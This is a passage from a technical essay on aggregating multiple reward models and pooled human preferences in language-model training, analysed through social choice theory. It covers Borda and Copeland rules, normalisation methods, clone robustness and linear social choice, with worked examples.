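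*GOPO* (2026) uses ranks in this way for a single reward model. In a group of G responses, the best gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and neighbouring ranks differ by 4/(G − 1). Averaging these advantages over several reward models would give the Borda rule on a different scale. For the five responses above, the averages are 1 for x, 0.67 for y, 0 and −1 for the copies, and −0.67 for w. Training would therefore push hardest towards x and hardest against its weaker copy, which is almost identical to x. If the network treats x and its copies alike, their advantages cancel and y gains most. If it can tell them apart, the strongest training signal comes from tiny differences between them, which may be noise in the reward models.

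Another way to combine rankings is to accept only comparisons with broad support. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to build a benchmark for reward models that score responses by a principle written in plain language. Four language models judged responses from ten models. An algorithm then looked for the longest list of responses, in one judge's order, in which enough judges (for example, three of the four) supported every pairwise comparison. Two people checked each result, and 1,002 rankings remained. The method avoids cycles by leaving out responses on which the judges disagree, so its rankings can be incomplete. Near-copies of a response can still affect the result, because they lengthen any list that includes them.

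Yu and colleagues' own reward model can also take a principle that combines several criteria and specifies which has priority. The developer then doesn't have to choose a formula, but the model must still settle conflicts that the principle doesn't cover, and the rule it uses for these is harder to inspect.

### Normalising before adding

Most developers combine rewards by adding them. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) still describes a weighted sum, followed by normalisation within the group, as a standard approach. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the developers of Kimi k1.5, a Chinese language model, combined automatic checks with learned reward models and added an explicitly weighted reward for length.

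Early evidence suggested that the choice of rule hardly matters. For *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained 12 preference models, each on GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements about one principle, such as factuality or conciseness. Williams combined their scores by weighted sum, minimum, lower third, median and product, among other rules, and used the combined scores to train small language models. When GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained versions of GPT-2-medium, the differences between rules were indistinguishable from noise. But some of the principles were fairly strongly correlated, and when all the preference models agree about two responses, every rule that satisfies the Pareto condition ranks them the same way. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about cases where the principles conflict.

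*MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that training with GRPO on summed rewards favours whichever reward has the highest variance. In the example, Model 1's scores span 9 points and the others' span 4 and 3, so the sum follows Model 1. *MO-GRPO* reweights the rewards by their variances, so rescaling a reward doesn't change the ranking. In tests on simple choice problems, machine translation and instruction following, this prevented the model from exploiting one reward at the expense of the others.

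*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then normalises again across the whole batch. The first two steps amount to variance voting, with the sampled responses as the options. In the example, y wins, and shifting or stretching one model's scores doesn't change this. The near-copies of x don't change it either, because tiny gaps in score remain tiny after normalisation.

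Adding a bad response to the group can change the ranking. Suppose a garbled response scores 0 under Model 1 and −100 under Models 2 and 3. Nearly all the variance in Models 2 and 3 now comes from that response, so their preference for y over w has almost no effect on the combined ranking. The order of the other three responses becomes w, x, y, the reverse of their order under both Model 2 and Model 3. The doomsday button had the same effect in the trolley experiments.

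Liu and colleagues begin their case for their method with an example of two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two tests. If the total rewards are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, although the better response has then passed both tests. Their method normalises each reward before adding them, which doubles the advantages in the second case. It does not distinguish three responses that score 1, 1, 0 on one test and 0, 0, 1 on the other, although they claim it does. The second reward is 1 minus the first, so the normalised values cancel. With two equally weighted rewards, this happens whenever all the totals are equal.

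*BalCapRL* (2026) argues more generally that adding rewards before normalising them discards information, because responses with equal totals get equal advantages however the points are divided. *LightningRL* (2026), which trains for accuracy and speed, reports that normalising each reward separately substantially reduces the share of response pairs with nearly equal advantages. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the rewards are comparable. If a point means the same on every reward, two responses with equal totals are equally good, and giving them different advantages is a mistake.

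Separate normalisation also changes the relative weight of the rewards from one prompt to the next. Suppose that 8 of 16 responses are correct and 15 are short enough, and that the only long one is correct. The long response's advantage before the final step is about −2.8, while a short wrong response gets about −0.7, although the plain sum would rank them equal. Because failing the length test is rare in this group, training pushes much harder against the long correct response than against a short wrong one.

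In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the method still usually did better than adding the rewards first. On tool calling, over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. With three rewards for code (tests passed, length and absence of crashes), programs passed about the same share of tests under both methods, but the method produced fewer programs that crashed or exceeded the length limit. For mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a hard competition for American school students.

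| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Add, then normalise | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Normalise, then add | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Add, then normalise; length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Normalise, then add; length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

AIME has only 30 problems a year, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence. Liu and colleagues' claim that their method is consistently better is also too strong, because this model was slightly more accurate with the ordinary method on two of the other four mathematics benchmarks.

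The last two rows show the effect of changing a reward instead of its weight. Liu and colleagues first tried to prioritize correctness by lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, but the share of overlong responses barely moved and rose clearly only at 0.25. They then replaced the length reward with the product of the two original rewards, which gives credit only for correct answers. Multiplying makes sense because both rewards are 0 or 1 and 0 means failure.

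With that change, a correct answer always beats a wrong one, and length matters only between correct answers. Correctness is then a dictator in Arrow's sense. This seems right when nobody prefers a short wrong answer to a long correct one. It would be a poor way to combine helpfulness with safety, where a slight gain on one shouldn't excuse a large loss on the other.

Normalisation doesn't show whether two reward models measure the same thing, either. In the example, y's win depends on Models 2 and 3, which rank the responses identically. If they are two versions of one helpfulness model, the developer has counted helpfulness twice. Removing one of them leaves a three-way tie under the Borda rule. *CorrGRPO* (2026) therefore normalises for the correlation between rewards. But correlation alone can't determine whether two models should count once or twice, because models that measure different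 things may also be correlated.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, reduce the conflict by applying each reward to the parts of a response it concerns. The language model reprocesses its response with and without the information that a reward's automatic check uses, and the tokens whose predicted probabilities change most get more of that reward's advantage. In tests on database queries, instructions with several constraints and tool calls, training converged faster and gave better results than with the comparison methods. This helps when formatting and correctness depend on different words, but the developer still has to weigh the rewards when they favor opposite changes to the same words.

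### Weights that change with the option

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) proves that giving an input less weight where it is less reliable can violate the Pareto condition if the weights are set separately for each option. In the paper's example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either scarce insulin in the left room or a patient in the right room. The robot has 60% credence in act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and 40% in a two-level version, which follows rules where they exist and calculates consequences elsewhere.

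| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism: score | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism: score | 4 | 3 |
| Act utilitarianism: adjusted credence | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism: adjusted credence | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The robot's computer is too weak to predict consequences well. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever its score depends on such predictions, then rescale the credences for each room to add up to 1. Both theories' scores for the left room depend on predictions, so their credences there stay at 60% and 40%. For the right room, the two-level theory uses a simple rule instead, to save lives, so its credence rises from 40% to 87%. The robot goes right, although both theories favour going left.

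The theorem shows that this must sometimes happen if two conditions hold. Inter-theoretic responsiveness requires that whenever one theory scores option a higher than some theory scores option b, a ranks ahead of b under some assignment of credences to the theories, where the credences can differ between the two options. Context surjectivity requires that the circumstances can turn any initial credences into any such assignment. For the proof, suppose every theory scores a below b, but one theory's score for a exceeds another's score for b. By the first condition, some assignment of credences puts a ahead of b, and by the second, some circumstances produce that assignment. Maximising expected choiceworthiness satisfies the first condition, because a comes out ahead when nearly all the credence for a is on the theory that scores it high and nearly all the credence for b is on the theory that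 scores it low.

Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox. A university can admit women at a higher rate than men in every department and still admit men at a higher rate overall, if more women apply to the most selective departments. They conclude that the violation isn't a problem and that the Pareto condition may be the wrong test when context matters.

That conclusion is hard to accept because it depends on comparing levels across theories. If act utilitarianism's scores were 6 and 5 instead of 1 and 0, the difference between the rooms would be the same, but the totals would become 5.2 and 3.26 and the robot would go left. With one set of credences for both rooms, adding a constant to a theory's scores does not change the robot's choice. The adjustment also treats a poor prediction as evidence against a moral theory. It would be better to correct each theory's estimate of what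 the insulin would achieve and leave the credences alone. If both theories still favoured the left room, the robot would have no reason to go right.

Combining reward models raises the same problem whenever their weights depend on the response. One of Williams's rules, a softened minimum, gives more weight to a response's lower scores. With the rule's temperature parameter set to 1, a response that two models score 1 and 2 gets a combined score of 1.27. A response they score 1.1 and 6 gets only 1.14, even though both models score it higher, because the 6 loses nearly all its weight. A second rule penalizes disagreement by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. If that multiple is 1, a response that three models score 4, 4 and 10 gets −2, while one they all score 3 gets 3.

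Williams requires a combined reward to move in a consistent direction as each score rises, but neither of these rules does. Even a weighted sum can violate the Pareto condition if a weight is negative. When Williams fitted the weights to human preferences, the model trained to detect sycophancy got a negative weight because people tended to prefer the more sycophantic responses. A developer can catch all three faults before training by raising one score at a time and checking that the combined reward never falls.

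## When one reward is learned from pooled comparisons

When a developer trains a single reward model on everyone's comparisons, the training loss determines how they are combined, so the developer doesn't have to choose a formula. With the Bradley-Terry loss and ideal data, the result is a Borda ranking.

### From the loss to the Borda score

Take a single prompt. Let D(y) be the probability that the developer draws response y for a comparison, and let P(y ≻ z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z. Write σ(t) for 1 / (1 + e^−t), the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model. With unlimited data, training minimises

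L(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z D(y) D(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

To find the best reward for y, differentiate with respect to r(y). The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t). Writing s for σ(r(y) − r(z)), the two terms that involve both y and z contribute

−D(y) D(z) [P(y ≻ z)(1 − s) − P(z ≻ y)s].

Because P(y ≻ z) and P(z ≻ y) add up to 1, this simplifies to D(y) D(z) [s − P(y ≻ z)]. Adding up over all z gives

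∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) Σ_z D(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

At the optimum this is zero, so for every response the developer might draw,

Σ_z D(z) P(y ≻ z) = Σ_z D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the chance that a random annotator prefers y to a randomly drawn response, counting a draw of y itself as half a win. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response y, so a response with a better chance of winning must have a higher reward. If the developer draws all responses equally often, the rewards rank the responses in the same order as the Borda rule.

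Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments. Bradley and Terry later rediscovered the equation. Those versions assumed that the probabilities came from a Bradley-Terry model. Lowell Anderson and three co-authors stated the ranking result in nearly its present form in 2009, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied it to RLHF. That paper treats the annotator's identity as hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model.

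The derivation assumes unlimited comparisons, independent draws of the two responses in each pair, and a reward function that can give each response any number. It also assumes that an optimum exists. If one response wins every comparison, there is no optimum, because raising its reward always lowers the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty on squared rewards, and prove that the result still holds when all pairs are equally likely. If some responses are likelier than others, the penalty on each reward must also be weighted by D(y). Otherwise it shrinks the rewards of rarely drawn responses more, which can change the ranking of responses.

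### The hiring case as training data

Suppose we replace Jason's three theories with groups of annotators, and the applicants with three responses to a prompt. As before, 30% of the annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, C, A, and 40% rank them C, A, B. The developer draws each response equally often.

| Response | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Total | Learned reward |
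|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | | 1.1 | 0.13 |
| A | | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.13 |

The order is C, A, B, the same as when Jason used the Borda rule. The rewards come from solving the equation above with A's reward set to zero. They match each response's total but not the individual comparisons. The trained model predicts that 57% of annotators prefer C to B, but 60% prefer B to C.

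The rewards also differ very little, as if the annotators were nearly indifferent, even though they split at least 60 to 40 on every pair. The majorities form a cycle, which a single number per response can't represent, so they mostly cancel out in the fitted rewards.

Small gaps in reward can still have large effects when a language model is trained on it. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for a model fully optimised for the reward, with a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and a larger β means stronger optimisation. If β is 10, training multiplies the odds of C over B by about 15, even though most annotators prefer B.

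### Who the opponents are

The Borda score depends on the opponents a response is likely to meet. If A, B and C make up shares a, b and c of the draws, C's lead over B is

0.4a − 0.1b − 0.1c = 0.5a − 0.1.

C's chance of winning is 40 percentage points higher than B's against A, but 10 points lower against B and against C. So C gets a higher reward than B only if A makes up more than a fifth of the opponents drawn. The next table gives each response's chance of winning.

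| Response | Equal shares | A 10%, B and C 45% each |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| B | 46.7% | 52.5% |
| C | 53.3% | 47.5% |

Changing the sample reverses the whole ranking. No annotator has changed their mind, and 60% still prefer B to C.

D thus serves as the measure that MacAskill and colleagues added to the Borda rule. The parallel is an inference, since they were writing about moral theories. But with D as the measure, their score for an option equals twice its chance of winning, minus 1, so both rank the options in the same order.

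A decision-maker is supposed to choose the measure for a reason, whereas D is usually a by-product of how the developer generated responses. If those responses came from the language model that is about to be trained, most comparisons will be against the answers it already gives most often. A response can then earn a high reward by beating these common answers, even if it loses to better ones that the model rarely produces.

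Each new round of data collection can change which option gets the highest reward. Suppose the first round favours C, and the trained model then produces C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each. If the developer collects new comparisons from that model, B gets the highest reward, with a 56% chance of winning a comparison, compared with 51% for C. If B comes to dominate the sample in the same way, A wins the next round, and if A dominates, C wins again. The developer could mistake these shifts for a change in public opinion.

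The general lesson still applies when a dataset doesn't fit a single D, for instance because the developer always compares an old model's response with a new one's. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that when annotators' choices carry little information, the Bradley-Terry fit depends on which pairs they compare, and how often, as much as on what they value. It also shows that annotators who pay more attention to some pairs than to others can produce cyclic data, so a cycle doesn't necessarily come from conflicting values.

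### Percentiles in place of stakes

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. If 80% of customers mildly prefer an answer that omits the grants, that answer wins 80% of its comparisons with one that mentions them, however much the information would help the other 20%. Adding up the benefits to all customers could instead favour the answer that mentions the grants.

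They also show that a response's Borda score is its average percentile across annotators. Its percentile for each annotator is the share of sampled responses that the annotator likes less, counting ties as half. Pooled training therefore puts everyone on the same scale from 0 to 1, much as the normalisation methods do for moral theories, but it uses only the order of each person's preferences. This limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which protects against fanatics but gives too little weight to people with unusually urgent needs.

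Siththaranjan and colleagues showed this effect in an experiment with artificial data. Each option is a number between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 is worth that number to everyone, while one above 0.8 is worth twice that number to half the annotators and nothing to the rest. Every option's average worth is therefore its own number. But an option at 0.79 wins 89% of its comparisons, and one at 0.9 wins only half. The learned rewards closely followed these win rates and departed from average worth.

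Borda scores and average utility give the same order if annotators' departures from the average are random, with the same well-behaved distribution for every response. But no method can guarantee the average-utility order from choices alone. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited data, an algorithm's estimate of the average reward difference can be wrong by any amount. For example, suppose each annotator chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. If their reward gaps are 10 and −10, the pooled data split almost exactly evenly, and the average gap is 0. If the gaps are 20 and −10, the data look practically the same, but the average gap is 5.

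The same analysis applies when the hidden context is a criterion instead of a person. In one public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

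| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful answer | Picks more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Pooling the comparisons produced a compromise between the two criteria that nobody had chosen. The last two rows use distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible scores for each response. Using a score near the bottom of that range penalises responses on which the criteria disagree, and this nearly halved the rate compared with the standard model trained on both criteria. The improvement comes from using these low scores, because the distributional model did worse than the standard one when it used average scores.

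The method can also reveal that a dataset mixes criteria. In another version, the response explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two together. The estimated ranges are less reliable than they look, because the training loss treats the scores of the two responses in a pair as independent draws even though the same annotator judged both. A developer who knows which criterion produced each label can instead train two reward models and combine them explicitly.

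### Which conditions pooled training meets

Under the idealised assumptions, Bradley-Terry training violates IIA, as the Borda rule does, but satisfies the Pareto condition. If everyone prefers x to y, then anyone who prefers y to a third response also prefers x to it, so x has the better chance of winning. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia) proves a version that doesn't require every pair to appear equally often. Suppose x beats y more often than it loses to y, and against every other option x has more wins and fewer losses than y. Then x gets at least as high a reward as y, because otherwise swapping their rewards would fit the data better.

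A comparison can be unanimous even when the data don't meet those requirements. Suppose different annotators judge different pairs, and a beats b in all 100 of their comparisons, b beats c in their only comparison, and c beats a in their only comparison. These three unanimous results form a cycle, so no ranking can respect them all. The guarantee also depends on the reward function being unrestricted. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that the guarantee can fail for polynomials of limited degree and for small neural networks.

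Noothigattu and colleagues' main result is that training is monotonic, meaning that one more recorded choice of a over b never lowers a's reward relative to any other option's and never raises b's. This seems like a minimal requirement, but it's hard to prove for models in general because every reward may shift when the data change.

Although the Borda rule is monotonic, people can gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the hiring data, the 30% who rank the responses A, B, C get their worst outcome, C. If they claim to prefer B whenever they see A and B together, the totals become 1.2 for B, 1.1 for C and 0.7 for A, so they get their second choice. The honesty result of Wojtowicz and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the total effect of many choices between two answers, not which of three responses gets the highest reward.

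Pairwise majority consistency requires that when the majorities form a ranking, the rewards follow it. Training can violate this condition. In Noothigattu and colleagues' example, a beats b by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The majorities rank the options a, b, c, but the Bradley-Terry rewards are 0 for a, 0.32 for b and −1.26 for c. The rewards put b first because its large win over c outweighs its narrow loss to a.

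This failure would occur even if the annotators compared every pair equally often, although Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, say that it depends on comparing some pairs more often than others. If the annotators split in the same proportions, b's total would be 0.4 + 0.91 = 1.31 and a's would be 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so b would still come first.

Noothigattu and colleagues drew random datasets in which the majorities rank three options, and found that Bradley-Terry training got the order wrong in 16.6% of them. The Borda result explains this rate. Let u, v and w be the margins by which a beats b, a beats c and b beats c, each between 0 and 1. With equal numbers of comparisons, b overtakes a when w > 2u + v, and c overtakes b when u > v + 2w. If all margins are equally likely, each event has probability 1/12, and they can't happen together, so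 the order is wrong one time in six. Real margins aren't uniform, so this rate isn't an estimate of how often training gets the order wrong in practice.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also warns that reward training can pass over a Condorcet winner. It can even pass over the response that most annotators rank first. If 60% rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and a response earns one point for each response ranked below it, then B averages 1.4 points and A averages 1.2.

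Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. Nobody ranks B last, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable responses over ones backed by a narrower majority. They also report the standard criticism that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Broad acceptability is probably worth having in a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer to a medical question, but it's a poor aim for one that writes poems.

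A developer who wants to respect majorities can label each pair with only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers already do this after collecting several judgements of each pair. With equal sampling, training then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. If the majorities form a ranking, training recovers it regardless of how often the developer draws each response. But a 51 to 49 majority then counts as much as a unanimous one. In the hiring data, each of the three responses wins one contest, so they tie under equal sampling, and under unequal sampling their order again depends on how often each is drawn.

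Noothigattu and colleagues also find that training violates separability, which requires that if the rewards learned from two datasets both rank a above c, the reward learned from the merged data does too. Suppose one team of annotators prefers a to c by 6 to 4 and c to b by 100 to 1. Another team also prefers a to c by 6 to 4, but prefers b to a by 100 to 1. The reward learned from either team's data ranks a above c. The reward learned from the merged data ranks c above b and b above a, because the two lopsided results outweigh the 12 to 8 preference for a over c.

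The reversal occurs because each team left one pair out. If both teams had compared every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry training would rank the options by total wins, and adding two sets of totals can't reverse an order they share. Separability is close to the consistency condition behind Young's argument for the Borda rule. The Thurstone-Mosteller model, which replaces the logistic curve with a normal one, can violate separability even when every pair is compared equally often. In simulations with three options and equal numbers of comparisons, it did so in about 1.5% of pairs of datasets.

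### Near-duplicate responses

Like the Borda rule, Bradley-Terry training is sensitive to clones. Suppose the developer's candidates for the hiring prompt are one version of A and three near-identical versions each of B and C. A's share of the draws then falls from a third to a seventh, below the one-fifth threshold, so B overtakes C. Halpern and colleagues point out that a developer can often remove exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to deal with.

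Procaccia and colleagues define robustness to approximate clones as a kind of continuity. A new response that is close enough to an existing one should receive nearly the same reward and should barely change the reward of any other response. They prove that standard training lacks this property and propose a weighted loss that satisfies it.

The weights depend on an embedding, which represents each response as a point in space so that similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. In the paper's example, the space is a square with responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights slightly,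 to 0.34 and 0.24. The copy's weight is 0.395, and the original's falls to 0.025. This uneven split matters little because annotators judge the two almost alike.

Training with this loss ranks responses by their weighted win rate. The developer has in effect replaced the accidental measure D with one based on geometry, so IIA and majority consistency can still fail.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the idea on the prompt "Describe Paris". A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The researchers trained reward models on two datasets, one with added near-copies and one without. Under standard training, adding the copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. Under the weighted loss, the averages for all three topics stayed roughly the same. This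 is evidence that the problem can occur with ordinary neural networks, even when each response appears in only one comparison. It doesn't show how common the problem is, because the annotators were simulated and, as the researchers note, real answers to this prompt might not divide as neatly by topic.

The weighted loss also inherits the difficulty that Tarsney raised about measures on options, because it requires a size for each option. The embedding and the boundaries of the space determine these sizes. Procaccia and colleagues got similar results with several choices of boundary, but an odd response can still receive a large weight because nothing else resembles it. Their proof also assumes that annotators value nearby responses almost equally. Two sets of medical instructions that differ only by the word "not" may lie close together in an embedding, but no annotator should value them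 almost equally.

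## When the reward function is too simple to respect agreement

Bradley-Terry training satisfies the Pareto condition if each response's reward can take any value. A real reward model calculates rewards from features of the text, so raising one response's reward also changes the rewards of others. This restriction alone can make the trained model rank two responses in the opposite order from every annotator.

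### Linear social choice

Ge and colleagues study a simple form of the restriction, which they call linear social choice. As in Dai and Fleisig's account, each response c has a list of d features, and its reward is their weighted sum:

r(c) = θ₁x₁(c) + θ₂x₂(c) + … + θ_d x_d(c).

The weights θ are a direction in the space of features, and the reward measures how far a response lies along it. Each annotator also has a direction and ranks the responses by it, but the developer sees only the rankings. An aggregation rule must combine these rankings into one ranking that a single direction can produce.

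Many rankings are impossible under a linear reward function. With one feature, for example, a response whose value lies between those of two others can never rank first. Pairwise majority consistency therefore requires a rule to return the majority ranking only when some choice of feature weights produces it.

The last layer of a typical reward model computes a weighted sum like this one. The description is exact if the developer trains only that layer, and approximate if training also changes the earlier layers.

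### How training overturns a unanimous preference

The theorem covers rules that choose θ by minimising a loss. For every annotator who prefers x to y, such a rule adds ℓ(r(y) − r(x)) to the total, and the Bradley-Terry loss is the case ℓ(t) = log(1 + eᵗ). Ge and colleagues prove that the rule violates both the Pareto condition and pairwise majority consistency if ℓ meets two requirements:

- some reward gap has a lower loss than a tie;
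- ℓ is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.

Most losses in practical use qualify, and the failure occurs even when the developer has every annotator's complete ranking.

Suppose the two features in the paper's construction are length and accuracy, each measured from an arbitrary baseline. Two thirds of the annotators give length a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 4. The other third want short answers and ignore accuracy, so their weights are −1 and 0. There are three responses and a near-copy of each.

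| Response | Length | Accuracy | Majority's score | Minority's score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a′ | 1.9 | 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b′ | 0.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c because c′ is shorter and more accurate. But the weights that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss over all 15 pairs are about 0.42 for length and 0.09 for accuracy, so c gets the higher reward. This mistake also violates pairwise majority consistency, because a linear reward could have reproduced the majority's ranking, which puts c′ above c.

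The loss depends only on which response each annotator prefers, so the majority's strong concern for accuracy has no direct effect. Every pair except c and c′ splits the annotators two to one. To fit these equal splits, the rewards of the three clusters must be roughly evenly spaced. The step from b to a is one unit of length, while the step from c to b is one unit of length and one of accuracy. The two steps can be worth about the same only if accuracy gets almost no weight.

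Ranking c′ above c would require more than twice as much weight on accuracy as on length. That would add about 0.05 to the loss on the other pairs and remove only about 0.02 from the loss on this one, because c and c′ are so similar that their rewards barely differ. Training therefore fits the large disputed differences and fails to rank c′ above c, even though everyone prefers c′.

The general proof follows the same plan. Ge and colleagues choose the majority's share so that the best reward for a, b and c alone puts positive weight on the first feature. They then place c′ close to c, with a little less of the first feature and so slight an advantage on the second that this reward still favours c. If the near-copies coincided with the originals, the loss would be four times the original loss plus a constant, and the best weights would stay the same. By continuity, they change very little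 when the copies are close enough. (The paper gives the majority weights of 1 and 1, which would rank c above c′. A heavier weight on accuracy, as in the table, corrects this.)

An unrestricted reward would avoid the mistake. If each of the six responses had its own adjustable reward, Bradley-Terry training would rank them by their total win rates, which are 2.33 for c′ and 1.33 for c. (It would tie c′ with b′, though, so it would still violate pairwise majority consistency.)

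Hollender and Kraiczy show that the construction needs only four responses, with a near-copy of just one. In two dimensions, three responses that don't lie on a line aren't enough, because a linear reward can produce any reward gaps between them and is in effect unrestricted.

They also explain the failure as the result of a limit on the size of the learned weights. Suppose a single annotator has weights of 0.5 and 1 and ranks three responses with features (1, 0), (−0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0) in that order. Without a limit, training can satisfy this annotator completely. But if the squares of the learned weights must add up to 1, the best choice is about 0.998 and 0.055, which puts the second response last. The first response differs from the others by at least one unit of the first feature, so training puts nearly all the allowed weight on that feature. When annotators disagree, the weights stay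 limited even without an explicit constraint, because large weights make the loss high for whoever is on the losing side of a disputed pair.

### Building the condition into the rule

Ge and colleagues show that if a developer labels each pair with only the majority's choice, minimising the loss on these labels satisfies pairwise majority consistency for practically any loss that never decreases. It can still violate the Pareto condition, as can every linear rule that uses only the majorities, because a unanimous pair gets the same kind of label as a narrowly decided one. In the paper's proof, the majorities form a ranking that no linear reward function can produce, so the rule has to return a different one. For any ranking it could return, some group of annotators with exactly these majorities would unanimously disagree with the order of at least one pair.

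The rule that Ge and colleagues propose therefore uses unanimity as well. Its name is leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, and it works as follows:

1. Give each response its Copeland score, the number of majority contests it wins.
2. List every pair on which all annotators agree, and require the final ranking to respect all of them.
3. Take the response with the highest score and check whether some direction ranks it first while meeting that requirement. If none does, try the response with the next highest score, and so on.
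4. Keep that response in first place and fill second place in the same way, then third, until every response has a place.

Each check is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. With m responses, there are at most about m²/2 checks, or two million for 2,000 responses.

The rule can always finish if each annotator's ranking comes from some direction, because any such ranking respects every pair on which the annotators all agree. The rule satisfies the Pareto condition and pairwise majority consistency. A response that most annotators rank first also comes first in the rule's ranking, and the winner stays first if an annotator moves it up. But like Bradley-Terry training, the rule violates separability.

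The Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the annotators, involves a similar trade-off. When Ge and colleagues restrict it to rankings that a direction can produce, it satisfies separability but not the Pareto condition. Requiring the ranking to match the annotators on every pair where they are unanimous restores the Pareto condition but loses separability.

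In the example with length and accuracy, the Copeland-based rule returns the majority's ranking exactly. That puts c′ above c, but the third of annotators who want shorter answers have no influence on any pair where the majority disagrees with them. Any rule that satisfies pairwise majority consistency has this drawback whenever more than half the annotators share one ranking.

The rule also determines only an order. Many different weights produce the same order with different gaps between the rewards, and the language model's later training depends on those gaps. A developer would have to choose the gaps on some other basis.

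The rule needs the majority's choice on each pair and a list of the unanimous pairs, but not complete rankings. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these by sampling, or by fitting a direction to each annotator's answers and inferring the rest. Unanimity is hard to estimate when there are many annotators, because a single dissenter on a pair means the Pareto condition no longer applies to it. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore think the condition is more relevant when the inputs are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If one response is better on all three, giving it the lower reward is hard to defend.

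### More flexible reward functions

Making the reward function more flexible does not always solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the annotators linear but let the reward be any polynomial in the features up to a fixed degree k. They prove that for every k, there is a dataset on which training violates both the Pareto condition and pairwise majority consistency. The proof needs only two features and three annotators, and it covers losses that are strictly convex, differentiable, bounded below and increasing at zero, including the Bradley-Terry loss.

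Two of the annotators care only about getting more of the first feature, and the third cares only about getting more of the second. All three agree on only one pair of responses, c₀ and c₁, because c₀ has slightly more of both features. Among the other responses, any gain in the first feature comes with a larger loss of the second, so the responses the majority likes best have the lowest sum of the two features.

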